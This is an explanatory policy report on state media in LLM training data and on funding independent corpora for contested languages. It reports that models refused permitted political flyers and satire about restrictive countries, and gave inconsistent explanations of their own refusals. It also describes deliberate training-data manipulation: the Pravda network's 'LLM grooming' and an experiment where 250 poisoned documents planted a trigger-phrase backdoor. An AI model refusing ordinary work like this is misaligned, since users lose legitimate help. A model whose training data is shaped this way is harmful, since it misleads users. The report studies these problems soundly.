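# Should democracies fund open training corpora for languages dominated by state media?

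## What is being proposed, and for which languages?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that produce text. A model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that can contain trillions of words, and developers take much of that text from the public web. In some languages, a government writes, directs or censors a large part of the political text online, and a model that learns from it may answer political questions much as that government would. Democracies could respond by funding collections of independent writing in those languages and giving them to any developer who wants them.

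### From web page to answer

Much training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its crawler, a program that visits sites and saves copies of their pages, gathers roughly two billion items for each monthly release, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Site owners can influence what it collects. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that crawlers may enter, though crawlers can ignore it, and a sitemap lists page addresses so that crawlers can collect the pages quickly. Common Crawl saves only the raw page, so if a site loads its articles through a script in the reader's browser, the archived copy won't contain them.

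Researchers then clean the archive and remove duplicates. One result is CulturaX, an open dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *State media control influences large language models* to trace Chinese state media text in training data.

The next step is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly tries to predict the following token across the whole corpus. Each error slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, and the model becomes likely to produce wording that recurs in the corpus. In post-training, developers teach the model how to answer questions, what to refuse and what tone to take. When a user asks something, the model uses its weights to generate an answer token by token. Many chatbots also search the web at that point, and a developer can block a bad site from the search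 at any time. Text that has already shaped the weights is much harder to remove, and DFRLab holds that doing so requires a full, expensive retraining.

Text archived by Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a model's training data. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not gone through post-training, the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the same test recovered nothing from "Reliable Russian News", a site in another Russian influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers filter their training data, and outsiders rarely know how. A publicly funded corpus might also go unused, since developers would not be obliged to train on it.

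A shortage of suitable data can also affect a model late in its development. A small team with little money at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, used free, open datasets to refine Meta's Llama 2. The datasets were written in the simplified characters of mainland China, and the team converted them to the traditional characters that Taiwan uses. The resulting chatbot answered questions about Taiwan in Beijing's terms. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) reports that the academy took it offline and blamed inadequate and biased data.

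A page that is free to read is not necessarily free to reuse. An open licence gives anyone permission in advance to copy, use and republish a work, sometimes on condition of credit. Without one, a developer who trains on a news article relies on legal arguments that courts have only begun to settle, and someone who republishes the article in a dataset takes a larger risk. In July 2025 a doctoral student at National Taiwan University, hoping to ease the shortage of traditional Chinese data, shared a free dataset that contained 140,000 articles from Taiwan's Central News Agency. The agency filed a criminal complaint, but the two sides settled and the student apologised, according to *讓AI讀書算犯法？* (2026) in the weekly magazine 今周刊.

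### Which languages count as contested

In this report, a contested language is one in which state-controlled media supply much of the freely available political text. A language is more likely to be contested when a state controls its press and most of its speakers live under that state. Waight and colleagues call a country language-exclusive if at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language live there, and they audited 37 such countries. In these countries, no large body of speakers abroad can offset what the home press publishes. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself make a language contested, since Iceland and Japan also meet it and have a free press.

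Chinese is the largest case. According to Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. People in Taiwan and emigrants write independently in Chinese, but there is far less of this writing than state text. Che-Yu Wu, an artist who runs an open knowledge base about Taiwan, told 今周刊 that traditional characters make up less than 1% of the Chinese text in mainstream models' training data. Wu is an advocate, and developers do not publish the numbers needed to confirm his figure.

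Turkmen is a small language, and most of its speakers live in Turkmenistan, where the state controls the press. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution's influence on models will be strongest where the language is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. If they are right, the same reasoning applies to an independent collection, and a few thousand articles might influence models more in Turkmen than a few million would in Chinese. It would be difficult to find people who can safely write them.

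Uyghur and Tibetan are minority languages in a state that governs in Chinese, and their first problem is a shortage of text and tools of any kind. Commercial developers have little reason to build good models for such small groups. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the Chinese state is therefore paying for models in these languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring what their speakers say. China announced a Tibetan language model in November 2025 (Tibetan Review, *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages*, 2025). The builders of that model could also use an open Tibetan corpus, so a project meant to help Tibetan speakers could harm them.

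Russian and Arabic are spread over several countries. Yang puts eight in ten Russian speakers inside Russia, but Russia is not among Waight and colleagues' 37 countries. The share depends a good deal on whether second-language speakers in neighbouring states are counted. Russian also has a large press in exile. Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries, whose governments finance rival media, so Arabic training data contains a great deal of state text that does not follow one party line. Both languages fit the definition, though less clearly than Turkmen does, and both already attract outside suppliers.

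### Why state text is so easy to collect

A government that wants to persuade people has a strong incentive to publish its text for free. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets have escaped the financial pressures that weakened newspapers in democracies, which may explain why they often have no paywall. Central direction also puts the same phrases on many sites, so a crawler collects them repeatedly.

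Independent publishers depend on subscriptions and advertising, so they restrict access to their work. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, writes in CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* that Russian and Chinese state outlets publish in English for free, while many leading American newsrooms charge readers or block AI crawlers. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* cites a PSG Consulting survey of more than 150 websites, which found that "very low" factual sites were about 90% accessible to AI crawlers and "high-factual" ones only 50%. The survey graded sites by accuracy and political leaning, not by ownership, so it supports the point about state media only indirectly.

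Censorship reduces the amount of independent text. China bans Wikipedia, and its government-backed replacement, Baidu Baike, had over 27 million entries in 2024, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to Yang. People also censor themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes citizens who avoid political subjects or use puns and code words, which leaves less plain political text for training models. Some independent journalism never becomes web text. A study of Russian media in exile by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) includes many small teams that work mainly on YouTube and Telegram, and web-page crawlers don't capture what journalists say in videos.

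Some states have gone further and now supply datasets ready for training. WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers subjects including history, law and current events, and its makers designed it to agree with "mainstream Chinese values". Pierson and Wang, in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, report that developers can download it in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. China's government is therefore already giving away a training corpus in at least two contested languages.

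### Three acts inside one proposal

The phrase "fund an open corpus" covers three different things that a government could do, and it could do any one of them alone.

A government could commission new reporting, essays or reference articles from people who write in the language. This is the slowest and most expensive option, and the one most open to the charge of counter-propaganda, because the text would not exist without the government's money.

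A funder could pay newspapers, publishers and archives to release existing work under an open licence, and cover the work of scanning paper and transcribing recordings. These collections can be large. The Russian Independent Media Archive, which the journalist Masha Gessen co-founded in 2023, holds the published work of 55 outlets since 2000, according to Nieman Reports' *How the Russian Independent Media Archive Is Defying Censorship*. The archive aims to preserve that work for readers, and releasing it as training data would ordinarily require a further agreement with the rights holders. The funder would not influence what the journalists wrote, but someone would still choose which outlets to include.

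Or it could publish a dataset, which means cleaning text that is already free to use, recording where each piece came from, and hosting the files. This is comparatively cheap and unlikely to cause much political controversy. But an open licence makes the data equally available to everyone, including censors. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warned that data from democracies is valuable for AI systems used for repression. The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that a state that has silenced its critics lacks examples of criticism to train its censorship software on, and may look for them abroad.

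### Who has asked for what

Yang and Roberts named the problem in October 2023, asked scholars and policymakers to pay it more attention, and set out a research agenda. In an August 2024 essay, Yang was less enthusiastic about technical remedies and judged that measures such as changing the volume of data would not be enough. Waight and colleagues, who include Yang and Roberts, think AI developers should look more carefully at what enters their training data in each language. DFRLab wants audits of archives such as Common Crawl so that developers can filter out propaganda before training. Siskind wants AI companies to bring credible journalism into their systems and to label state media and rank it lower. Most of these requests are addressed to companies or researchers, and most concern removing or demoting bad text.

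The call for public money comes instead from the open data movement. The French start-up Pleias released Common Corpus, a very large collection of public-domain and permissively licensed text, with support from France's culture ministry. Just over a year later, the writer Glyn Moody argued in Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* that more governments should support the corpus. He cites copyright and transparency as reasons, but does not mention state media or single out the languages they dominate.

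Democracies already pay for text in their own languages. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, gives several examples: about €30,000 a year for the Slovak national corpus, close to €1 million a year in Estonia, almost €10 million in Lithuania, and €1 billion over five years for a Spanish plan that covers Spanish and the country's regional languages. Governments can evidently afford this. But Slovak and Estonian are not contested languages, and these governments are buying better service for their own citizens.

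Taiwan comes nearest to the full proposal. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened a Sovereign AI Training Corpus on 24 December 2025, with 600 million tokens and a standard set of licence terms, according to MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online*. The ministry speaks of language and culture, but 中央社's *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式AI 對抗中國內容影響* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that Taiwan is developing its own models to counter the Chinese content on which other models train. By December 2026 the corpus had reached 6.5 billion tokens, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍* (2026). That is still only about a thousandth of the size of CulturaX across all its languages.

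The corpus's contents matter more than its size. The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion of those tokens, in research on subjects such as water quality and climate. 今周刊's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間* (2026) reports that only 111 of the 7,161 datasets came from outside government in October 2026, and points to a copyright law that makes no provision for AI training. A democracy has thus built a public corpus in a contested language mostly from its own official documents, because it could license them. The corpus holds little of the independent political writing needed to offset state media.

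No government or research institute appears to have proposed that democracies fund openly licensed, independent text in languages dominated by another state's media. Each part of the idea has advocates, though, and some parts have budgets.

### The broadcasting precedent

Democracies have, however, paid for independent news in other countries' languages for more than eighty years. The United States founded Voice of America in 1942 to counter Nazi propaganda. Radio Free Europe followed in 1950, broadcasting to the Soviet bloc, and later merged with Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union. Index on Censorship describes Voice of America and Radio Free Europe as founded in response to authoritarian propaganda. Radio Free Asia has been on the air since 1996 with American funding and has reported in languages that include Chinese, Tibetan and Uyghur. The BBC World Service, Britain's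 international broadcaster, dates from 1932 and has long received government money.

Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia are surrogate broadcasters, which report a country's domestic news because its own media are not free to. A corpus of independent Turkmen or Tibetan text would do something similar for language models, and it would raise the questions these stations have faced since they began, about who listens, whether it changes anything, and whether the government funding it can avoid interfering. It would also depend on political goodwill. On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the elimination "to the maximum extent" of the agency that funds the American stations. The Blinken OSA Archivum, a Budapest archive that keeps Radio Free Europe's research records, protested at the time. Mitzi Perdue, in CEPA's *Russian propaganda infects AI chatbots*, treats the weakening of these stations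 and the spread of Russian falsehoods in chatbots as parts of one failure, though the remedies she discusses are ways to trace and audit information.

Unlike a broadcaster's audience, someone who reads a chatbot's answer does not know which texts shaped it. People in Russian-occupied Ukraine who watch Voice of America under false names, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy reports, have chosen the station and know who runs it. Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, told Pierson and Wang that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". He was talking about the *People's Daily*, but the same would apply to an article that a democracy had paid for.

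## Does state media already shape what language models say?

Government control of the press already affects what American chatbots say about politics, according to six studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 countries. The evidence is strong but partly indirect, because AI companies do not disclose their training data.

The China studies start from a sample of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. The sample includes 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022. Members of the team had traced these articles to central government scripts in earlier work. The other 198,872 articles come from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's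 Publicity Department.

### State text in the training data

Waight and colleagues first looked for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which holds about 190 million documents. They scored the similarity of documents from 0 to 1, based on shared five-word sequences, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check the cut-off. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one thought that 85.6% involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

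About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that contained political keywords, such as the names of leaders and party bodies, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the average rate. Training on CulturaX therefore exposes a model to little state-coordinated text overall, but to much more when the subject is China's leadership.

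*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article for a general audience in Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in a typical training set than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That number overstates the gap because it counts state text found on any website but only Wikipedia pages hosted by Wikipedia itself, leaving out copies on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state text, the ratio fell to about 12.

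Only 12% of the matching documents came from websites the team could identify as Chinese government sites or news outlets. The rest came from other sites that had reprinted parts of an official article or used the same standard official phrases. A developer who blocked every known state outlet would therefore leave most of this text in. Removing duplicates also has limits. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, advises developers not to treat thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices (Tang 2026, *Meta Oversight Board study*, Associated Press). But CulturaX's creators had already removed duplicates. Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a state article, so a program that looks for whole copies would probably not remove them.

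The training data of ChatGPT and Claude isn't open to inspection as CulturaX is, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised state phrases. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending, allowing for small differences. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. The state phrases were harder to predict from general knowledge of Chinese, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

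These percentages don't measure how much state media the companies used, because the team chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. Some were party slogans, such as a call to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences", which a model could have learned from almost any official page. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three-sentence passages drawn at random from widely printed scripted articles, and again found that models could reproduce some of them.

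The team later ran the phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, reports higher rates in newer and larger models. This was expected, since larger models generally memorise more, but some of the increase may come from the new test being more lenient. It accepted the correct ending anywhere in a model's continuation, and the newer models could write continuations up to four times as long.

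### The same question in Chinese and English

A model that answers in Chinese tends to draw more on the Chinese text it learned from. If state media influence that text, the model's answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction with GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model.

Waight and colleagues asked the model the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was originally in Chinese, chose the one that reflected better on its subject. For 70 questions about China, they chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce. The team had registered the design in advance, so it could not pick a favourable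 analysis afterwards.

A larger version used 828 questions about six countries, with a language model as the judge. For questions about China, the judge rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable to China in 72.6% of pairs from GPT-3.5, 84.0% from GPT-4o, 68.8% from Claude Sonnet, and 88.2% from the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This difference is easier to explain if the models learned from a press that treats some foreign governments more gently than others, since a generally politer style in Chinese should affect answers about every country.

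The percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much, and the difference can be modest. In one of Tang's examples, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'" Neither answer is party propaganda, though only the English one gives the reader a clear assessment. These comparisons also treat English as the reference point, which is open to dispute.

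Researchers wrote the questions in that study, and ordinary users might ask different things. For the fifth study, the team therefore took questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which supplied 822, and from two Chinese question-and-answer websites, which supplied another 130. All the commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that people volunteer their conversations to WildChat and may not resemble other users. The objection is fair, and the questions from the two websites only partly address it, since people there were writing to other people rather than to a chatbot.

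In half of the political requests the team sampled from Chinese speakers in WildChat, users asked ChatGPT to write something, typically a school essay or a document for work. Only 30% were for information or an opinion. A slanted answer may therefore reach people who never used the chatbot, because a user has handed it in or circulated it under their own name.

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the companies that made the models it tested had largely retired them by the time it appeared. The team therefore repeated the comparison on nine models from 2026. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, according to *Model Audit* on the companion website. This time, a panel of six language models judged the answers. The team also left out any question that a model had refused to answer in either language, which excluded more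 than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, had a small gap between the languages, scoring 0.59 where 0.5 means no difference. But it was the most favourable to China of all the models in both languages. Its English answers described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase. Because the test measures the difference between languages, it can miss a slant that a developer has built into both. It is a better test of American models, whose developers have no obvious reason to flatter Beijing in Chinese.

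### From China to 37 countries

If the explanation is right, other governments that control their press should have a similar effect. Waight and colleagues tested this in their sixth study, which covered the 37 language-exclusive countries, each home to most speakers of its language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country about the country, its leaders and its institutions, once in English and once in the local language. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by Reporters Without Borders.

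The local-language answer was more often the favourable one in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, and the OpenAI models were sometimes slightly more critical in the local language. The team suggests that competing news outlets publish more negative stories because readers want them.

The rerun added China to the chart and used newer models. *Cross-National Audit* describes the method, which again used several judges and excluded refusals. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the questions, so the exclusions can have had little effect on its result. Good Authority reports that GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, with countries such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam at the unfree end.

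This is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues say. Turkmenistan and Norway differ in much more than press freedom. Far less text exists in Turkmen than in Norwegian, and a model with little information about a country may give bland answers about its government. The researchers tested for general blandness by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original correlation also held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. But no such check can separate press control from everything that accompanies it. For example, people write less criticism online where the police arrest critics, whatever the newspapers print.

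The China studies make a causal reading plausible because they follow the process step by step. State text is present in open training data, and commercial models can recite some of it. Further training on scripted news made a small open model's answers more favourable to the government. Commercial models also show the language gap one would expect if state media influenced their answers. No one has run the decisive experiment, which would be to train a large commercial model with and without state media and compare the two.

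### Other explanations

Another possible explanation is that people write more warmly about their own country in their own language, so Chinese speakers may be more positive about China than English speakers are, even without government influence. This probably accounts for part of the gap, and in the small open model even ordinary Chinese web text raised favourability somewhat. But scripted news raised it more, and if national warmth were the main cause, answers in Danish or Norwegian should also favour the home government, which they do not.

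A government that controls the press adds propaganda and censors criticism, and either could make a model's answers more favourable to it. The comparisons between languages can't separate the two effects, but which one dominates affects how large the proposed corpora would need to be. If models lean towards a government mainly because their training data contains so little criticism of it, a modest amount of independent writing might help. If the cause is the volume of official text, a corpus would have to be large enough to offset it, or developers would have to filter their data.

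Post-training could also produce a gap between languages. An American company might train its model to discuss authoritarian governments frankly but do most of that work in English, leaving answers in other languages closer to what the model first learned. Another *Nature* referee, by contrast, argued that the findings were unsurprising because models obviously reflect their training data. Waight and colleagues replied that this was not obvious. A model uses many of the same weights for every language, and other researchers have found that post-training in one language carries over to others, so post-training could have cancelled out the effect of state media.

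The two accounts are compatible. State-influenced text may create the slant, and post-training may then correct it better in English than in Chinese or Turkmen. If so, companies could narrow the gap without a new corpus by doing more post-training in other languages. The team notes that a company could also hide the gap by silently translating every question, which would leave the influence on the training data in place.

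Using language models as judges is a smaller worry. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so a judge's bias towards its own company's models would not favour either answer. In the fourth study, the researchers also had three human assistants label a sample and used those labels to correct for the judge's errors, which barely changed the results. The 37-country study has no comparable human check. It relies on models to judge machine-translated political text, in some cases from languages they handle poorly, so its figures for individual countries are less reliable than the overall trend.

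### Refusals in English

A July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, seems at first to point the same way. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies by requesting protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. All the requests were in English and came from an address in Australia. Five of the places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

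The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the others. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a flyer in all five attempts for both Donald Trump and King Charles, but refused all five requests for flyers against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. After adjusting for differences between models and between targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise because the sample included only ten places, and the plausible range is 2.75 to 27.

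The Board acknowledges that its design can't show that training data caused the refusals, because it observed only the models' outputs. A refusal could come from associations in the training data, post-training, a company's deliberate policy or a mixture of these. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Several models' explanations cited a rule against criticising any world leader, but the same models then criticised leaders of democracies.

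Some details suggest that caution explains these results better than absorbed propaganda does. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, which suggests that some models avoid politically sensitive places regardless of their laws. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, although it was presumably trained on much of the same web as its competitors. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They advised against protesting more often in the restrictive countries, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the freer countries. A model that had simply absorbed state media would be more likely to praise the government than to warn users that protesting is dangerous.

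The Board suspects that post-training explains the more consistent behaviour and that training data contributes weaker associations. If so, a new corpus would do little to change the consistent behaviour. More independent writing on Thailand might improve a model's answers about the monarchy, but it wouldn't stop the model from refusing to write the flyer.

DeepSeek's models are a separate case. In English, DeepSeek-V3 offered a clear opinion about China 60 times, and all 60 were favourable to the authorities. A Chinese company has to satisfy its regulators, and an independent corpus would not change that.

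### Text published for machines to read

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence language models. The scripted articles were written for newspaper readers, and their effect on AI seems to have been accidental. But the researchers expect governments to try this, and one Russian operation appears to have already started.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish millions of items. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models, a practice that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls "LLM grooming". Its sites publish sitemaps that help crawlers. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

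The amount has grown rapidly from almost nothing but is still a tiny share of an archive of billions of pages. DFRLab predicts that the material will skew models' future answers, particularly in languages with less training data. It could not test this because the largest open model suitable for its memorisation test was trained on data from 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The audit therefore shows that Pravda's text is available to developers, but not whether any model has learned from it.

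DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The researchers taught models to produce gibberish after a secret trigger phrase. Changing how a model describes a war in its ordinary answers is a different task, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take.

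Deliberate efforts can also fail for simple technical reasons. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, loaded most of its articles through scripts, so Common Crawl saved those pages without the text. Its press releases used simpler pages and were captured better. Meta's Llama 3.1 could reproduce almost word for word one in which the state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War.

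The RT article that Llama also reproduced was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab believes such stories have an outsized influence because few outlets outside Russia write about the subject. If so, the most useful independent text might be plain reporting on topics that only state media cover, and a funder could look for those gaps before paying for anything else.

State media can also reach a chatbot's answers through web search. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) argues in a memo that these searches often send users to state media because so much prominent Western reporting is behind paywalls. A downloadable training dataset would not change those search results. If the independent articles in it were also free to read on ordinary websites, they might help with both training and search.

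States can also give developers a finished dataset directly, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory does with WanJuan. Others may do this work for a government without being asked. An online community had already added nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a party education app, to a large Chinese training corpus, so Waight and colleagues did not have to collect them. The articles are cleaned and in a single file on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, so any developer who wants political text in Chinese can download them. The documented Russian effort consists of web pages, and it is unclear whether the state offers a comparable dataset.

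## Would adding independent text change a model's answers?

Adding text to a model's training data can change its answers to political questions, sometimes with only a few thousand examples. But the experiments that show this added state media or ordinary web pages. No one appears to have added independent journalism to training data dominated by state media and measured the effect. The case for a corpus therefore depends on related experiments and some arithmetic. There are also cheaper remedies to compare a corpus with.

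### What happened when researchers added state news

Waight and colleagues ran the closest experiment as the third of their six studies. They took Llama 2 13b, a small open model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave it continued pretraining, which means further training of a finished model on extra documents. They did this separately with three collections:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
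- articles from state-controlled newspapers that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, minus any that resembled state-coordinated media

Each version of the model was trained on up to 64,000 examples, each a stretch of text of at most 512 tokens. The two news collections held 41,517 articles each. The team saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples and used the same English instructions to teach every copy to answer questions. It then asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China's government, so a score of 50% would mean no change.

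After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, so much of the change came in the first tenth of the training. Some answers reversed. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After the full course of scripted news, the model answered that China is a democracy. The version trained on unscripted state news answered that China is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system.

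The ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable, though less so than scripted news. The version trained on them still called China an autocracy, but it said local elections are fair and described the electoral system as multi-party. The original model had called the elections fair only "to a certain extent". One answer is weak evidence, but the model's answers also became more favourable overall. People who write on the Chinese web live with censorship, so removing official wording from their pages doesn't make the rest independent. It is also possible that any Chinese text would have drawn the model away from the English sources behind its original answers. Either way, a funder can't assume that more text in the language will help.

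State-controlled newspapers published both scripted and unscripted articles on similar topics, but the scripted ones had a larger effect. Waight and colleagues suggest that models easily pick up ideas that an institution always words the same way. Independent journalists don't write like that, so each of their articles may have less effect. Text other than propaganda can still influence a model, though. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, the team found signs that public health agencies also shape answers in their own languages.

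Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean, the same order as their token overlap with simplified Chinese. Independent writing from Taiwan, which uses traditional characters, might therefore improve answers in simplified Chinese, although the team tested only whether simplified Chinese text affected the other languages.

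The main results held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Both models are small by current standards, and both were trained on the added text last. Good Authority urges caution about the result because recent training examples tend to affect a model more, and later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. A commercial developer would normally mix new documents with trillions of other tokens, so each would probably have less effect.

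### Two encyclopedias

An older study directly compares state-censored text with a freer alternative. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) used word embeddings, a simpler technology than today's language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Other researchers had used the same method to build one set of embeddings from Baidu Baike and another from Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu Baike's editors must register their real names and submit changes for review.

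Yang and Roberts measured whether political terms were closer to words such as "stability" and "prosperity" or to words such as "chaos" and "decline". Terms for democracy were closer to the negative words in Baidu's version than in Wikipedia's, with an effect size of 0.50, which researchers usually call medium. The effect size was 0.66 for terms about collective action, such as protests and petitions. Terms for the Communist Party were closer to the positive words in Baidu's version, with a large effect size of 1.05.

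The differences also affected whether programs labelled news headlines positive or negative. The researchers trained the programs on the same 5,000 headlines but with different embeddings. One test headline reported that Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A program using Baidu's embeddings labelled it negative, while one using Wikipedia's labelled it positive, as the human readers had.

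Overall accuracy barely differed, at 82.8% for Baidu's embeddings and 81.6% for Wikipedia's with the best type of program. A developer comparing only accuracy would have slightly favored the censored source and missed the political difference. If the same is true of modern models, the funders of a corpus would need to publish political tests along with the text, because ordinary benchmarks wouldn't show the corpus's value.

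Wikipedia also covered subjects that Baidu avoided more thoroughly. It was only a sixteenth of Baidu Baike's size, but it had more links to the pages of 12 of the 18 dissidents and other denounced figures the researchers checked. A small independent collection can evidently contain facts that a much larger censored one lacks.

The study still doesn't show how adding a corpus would change a model's answers. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of censorship from the effects of other differences between the two encyclopedias, such as who chooses to edit them. They also compared one encyclopedia with the other, whereas a developer would add independent text to a model's existing training data.

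### The missing experiment

Two recent studies tested whether adding other text weakens a slant, though neither used independent journalism. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that were trained further on 200 economics examples with a left-wing or right-wing slant. The slant spread to unrelated subjects. Repeating the training with 200 neutral examples mixed in, on subjects such as programming and productivity, halved the left-wing version's average shift from 0.20 to 0.10. That shift was still detectable in all ten subject areas, compared with only two for the right-wing version.

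The researchers link this asymmetry to GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left, which the right-wing examples had to work against. Similarly, if a model already leans towards the government in a contested language, other text might dilute the effect of independent articles more easily than that of state media. This is speculative, because adding 200 examples to a finished model is very different from pretraining.

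In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to 40,000 training samples on a narrow subject. The extra text greatly reduced the traces that the narrow training left in the models' internal activity, though the size of the reduction varied between models. This supports the general idea that adding other text dilutes the effect of narrow training, but the researchers didn't measure political answers.

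The missing experiment is to train an open model on a mix with a known share of state text, then add independent articles in several amounts, shuffled among the other documents. A comparison model would get the same amount of apolitical text instead, to show whether the articles' content matters or only the volume of added text. Waight and colleagues measured favourability, but the test should also score accuracy, because a model could become more hostile to a government without becoming better informed.

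A pilot could be inexpensive. Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 13b partly because it fits on a single high-end graphics chip. A government could run a similar test with a few thousand existing articles before paying anyone to write new ones.

### How much text would it take?

Without that experiment, we can use arithmetic to estimate roughly how much independent text would dilute state-coordinated text. In CulturaX, state-coordinated text made up about 24% of documents containing the most affected political keyword. If a funder adds *x* times as many independent documents as the topic already has, the state share falls to 24% ÷ (1 + *x*). Adding a tenth as many documents lowers it only to about 22%. Halving it requires doubling the total number of documents on the topic, whatever the starting share.

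Deleting state text is more efficient than adding independent text. To halve state text's share of the documents, *s*, a developer must delete 1 ÷ (2 − *s*) of the state documents, or about 57% when *s* is 0.24. The table applies both methods to a topic with 1,000 documents, 240 of them state text.

| Target state share | Independent documents to add | State documents to delete instead |
|---|---:|---:|
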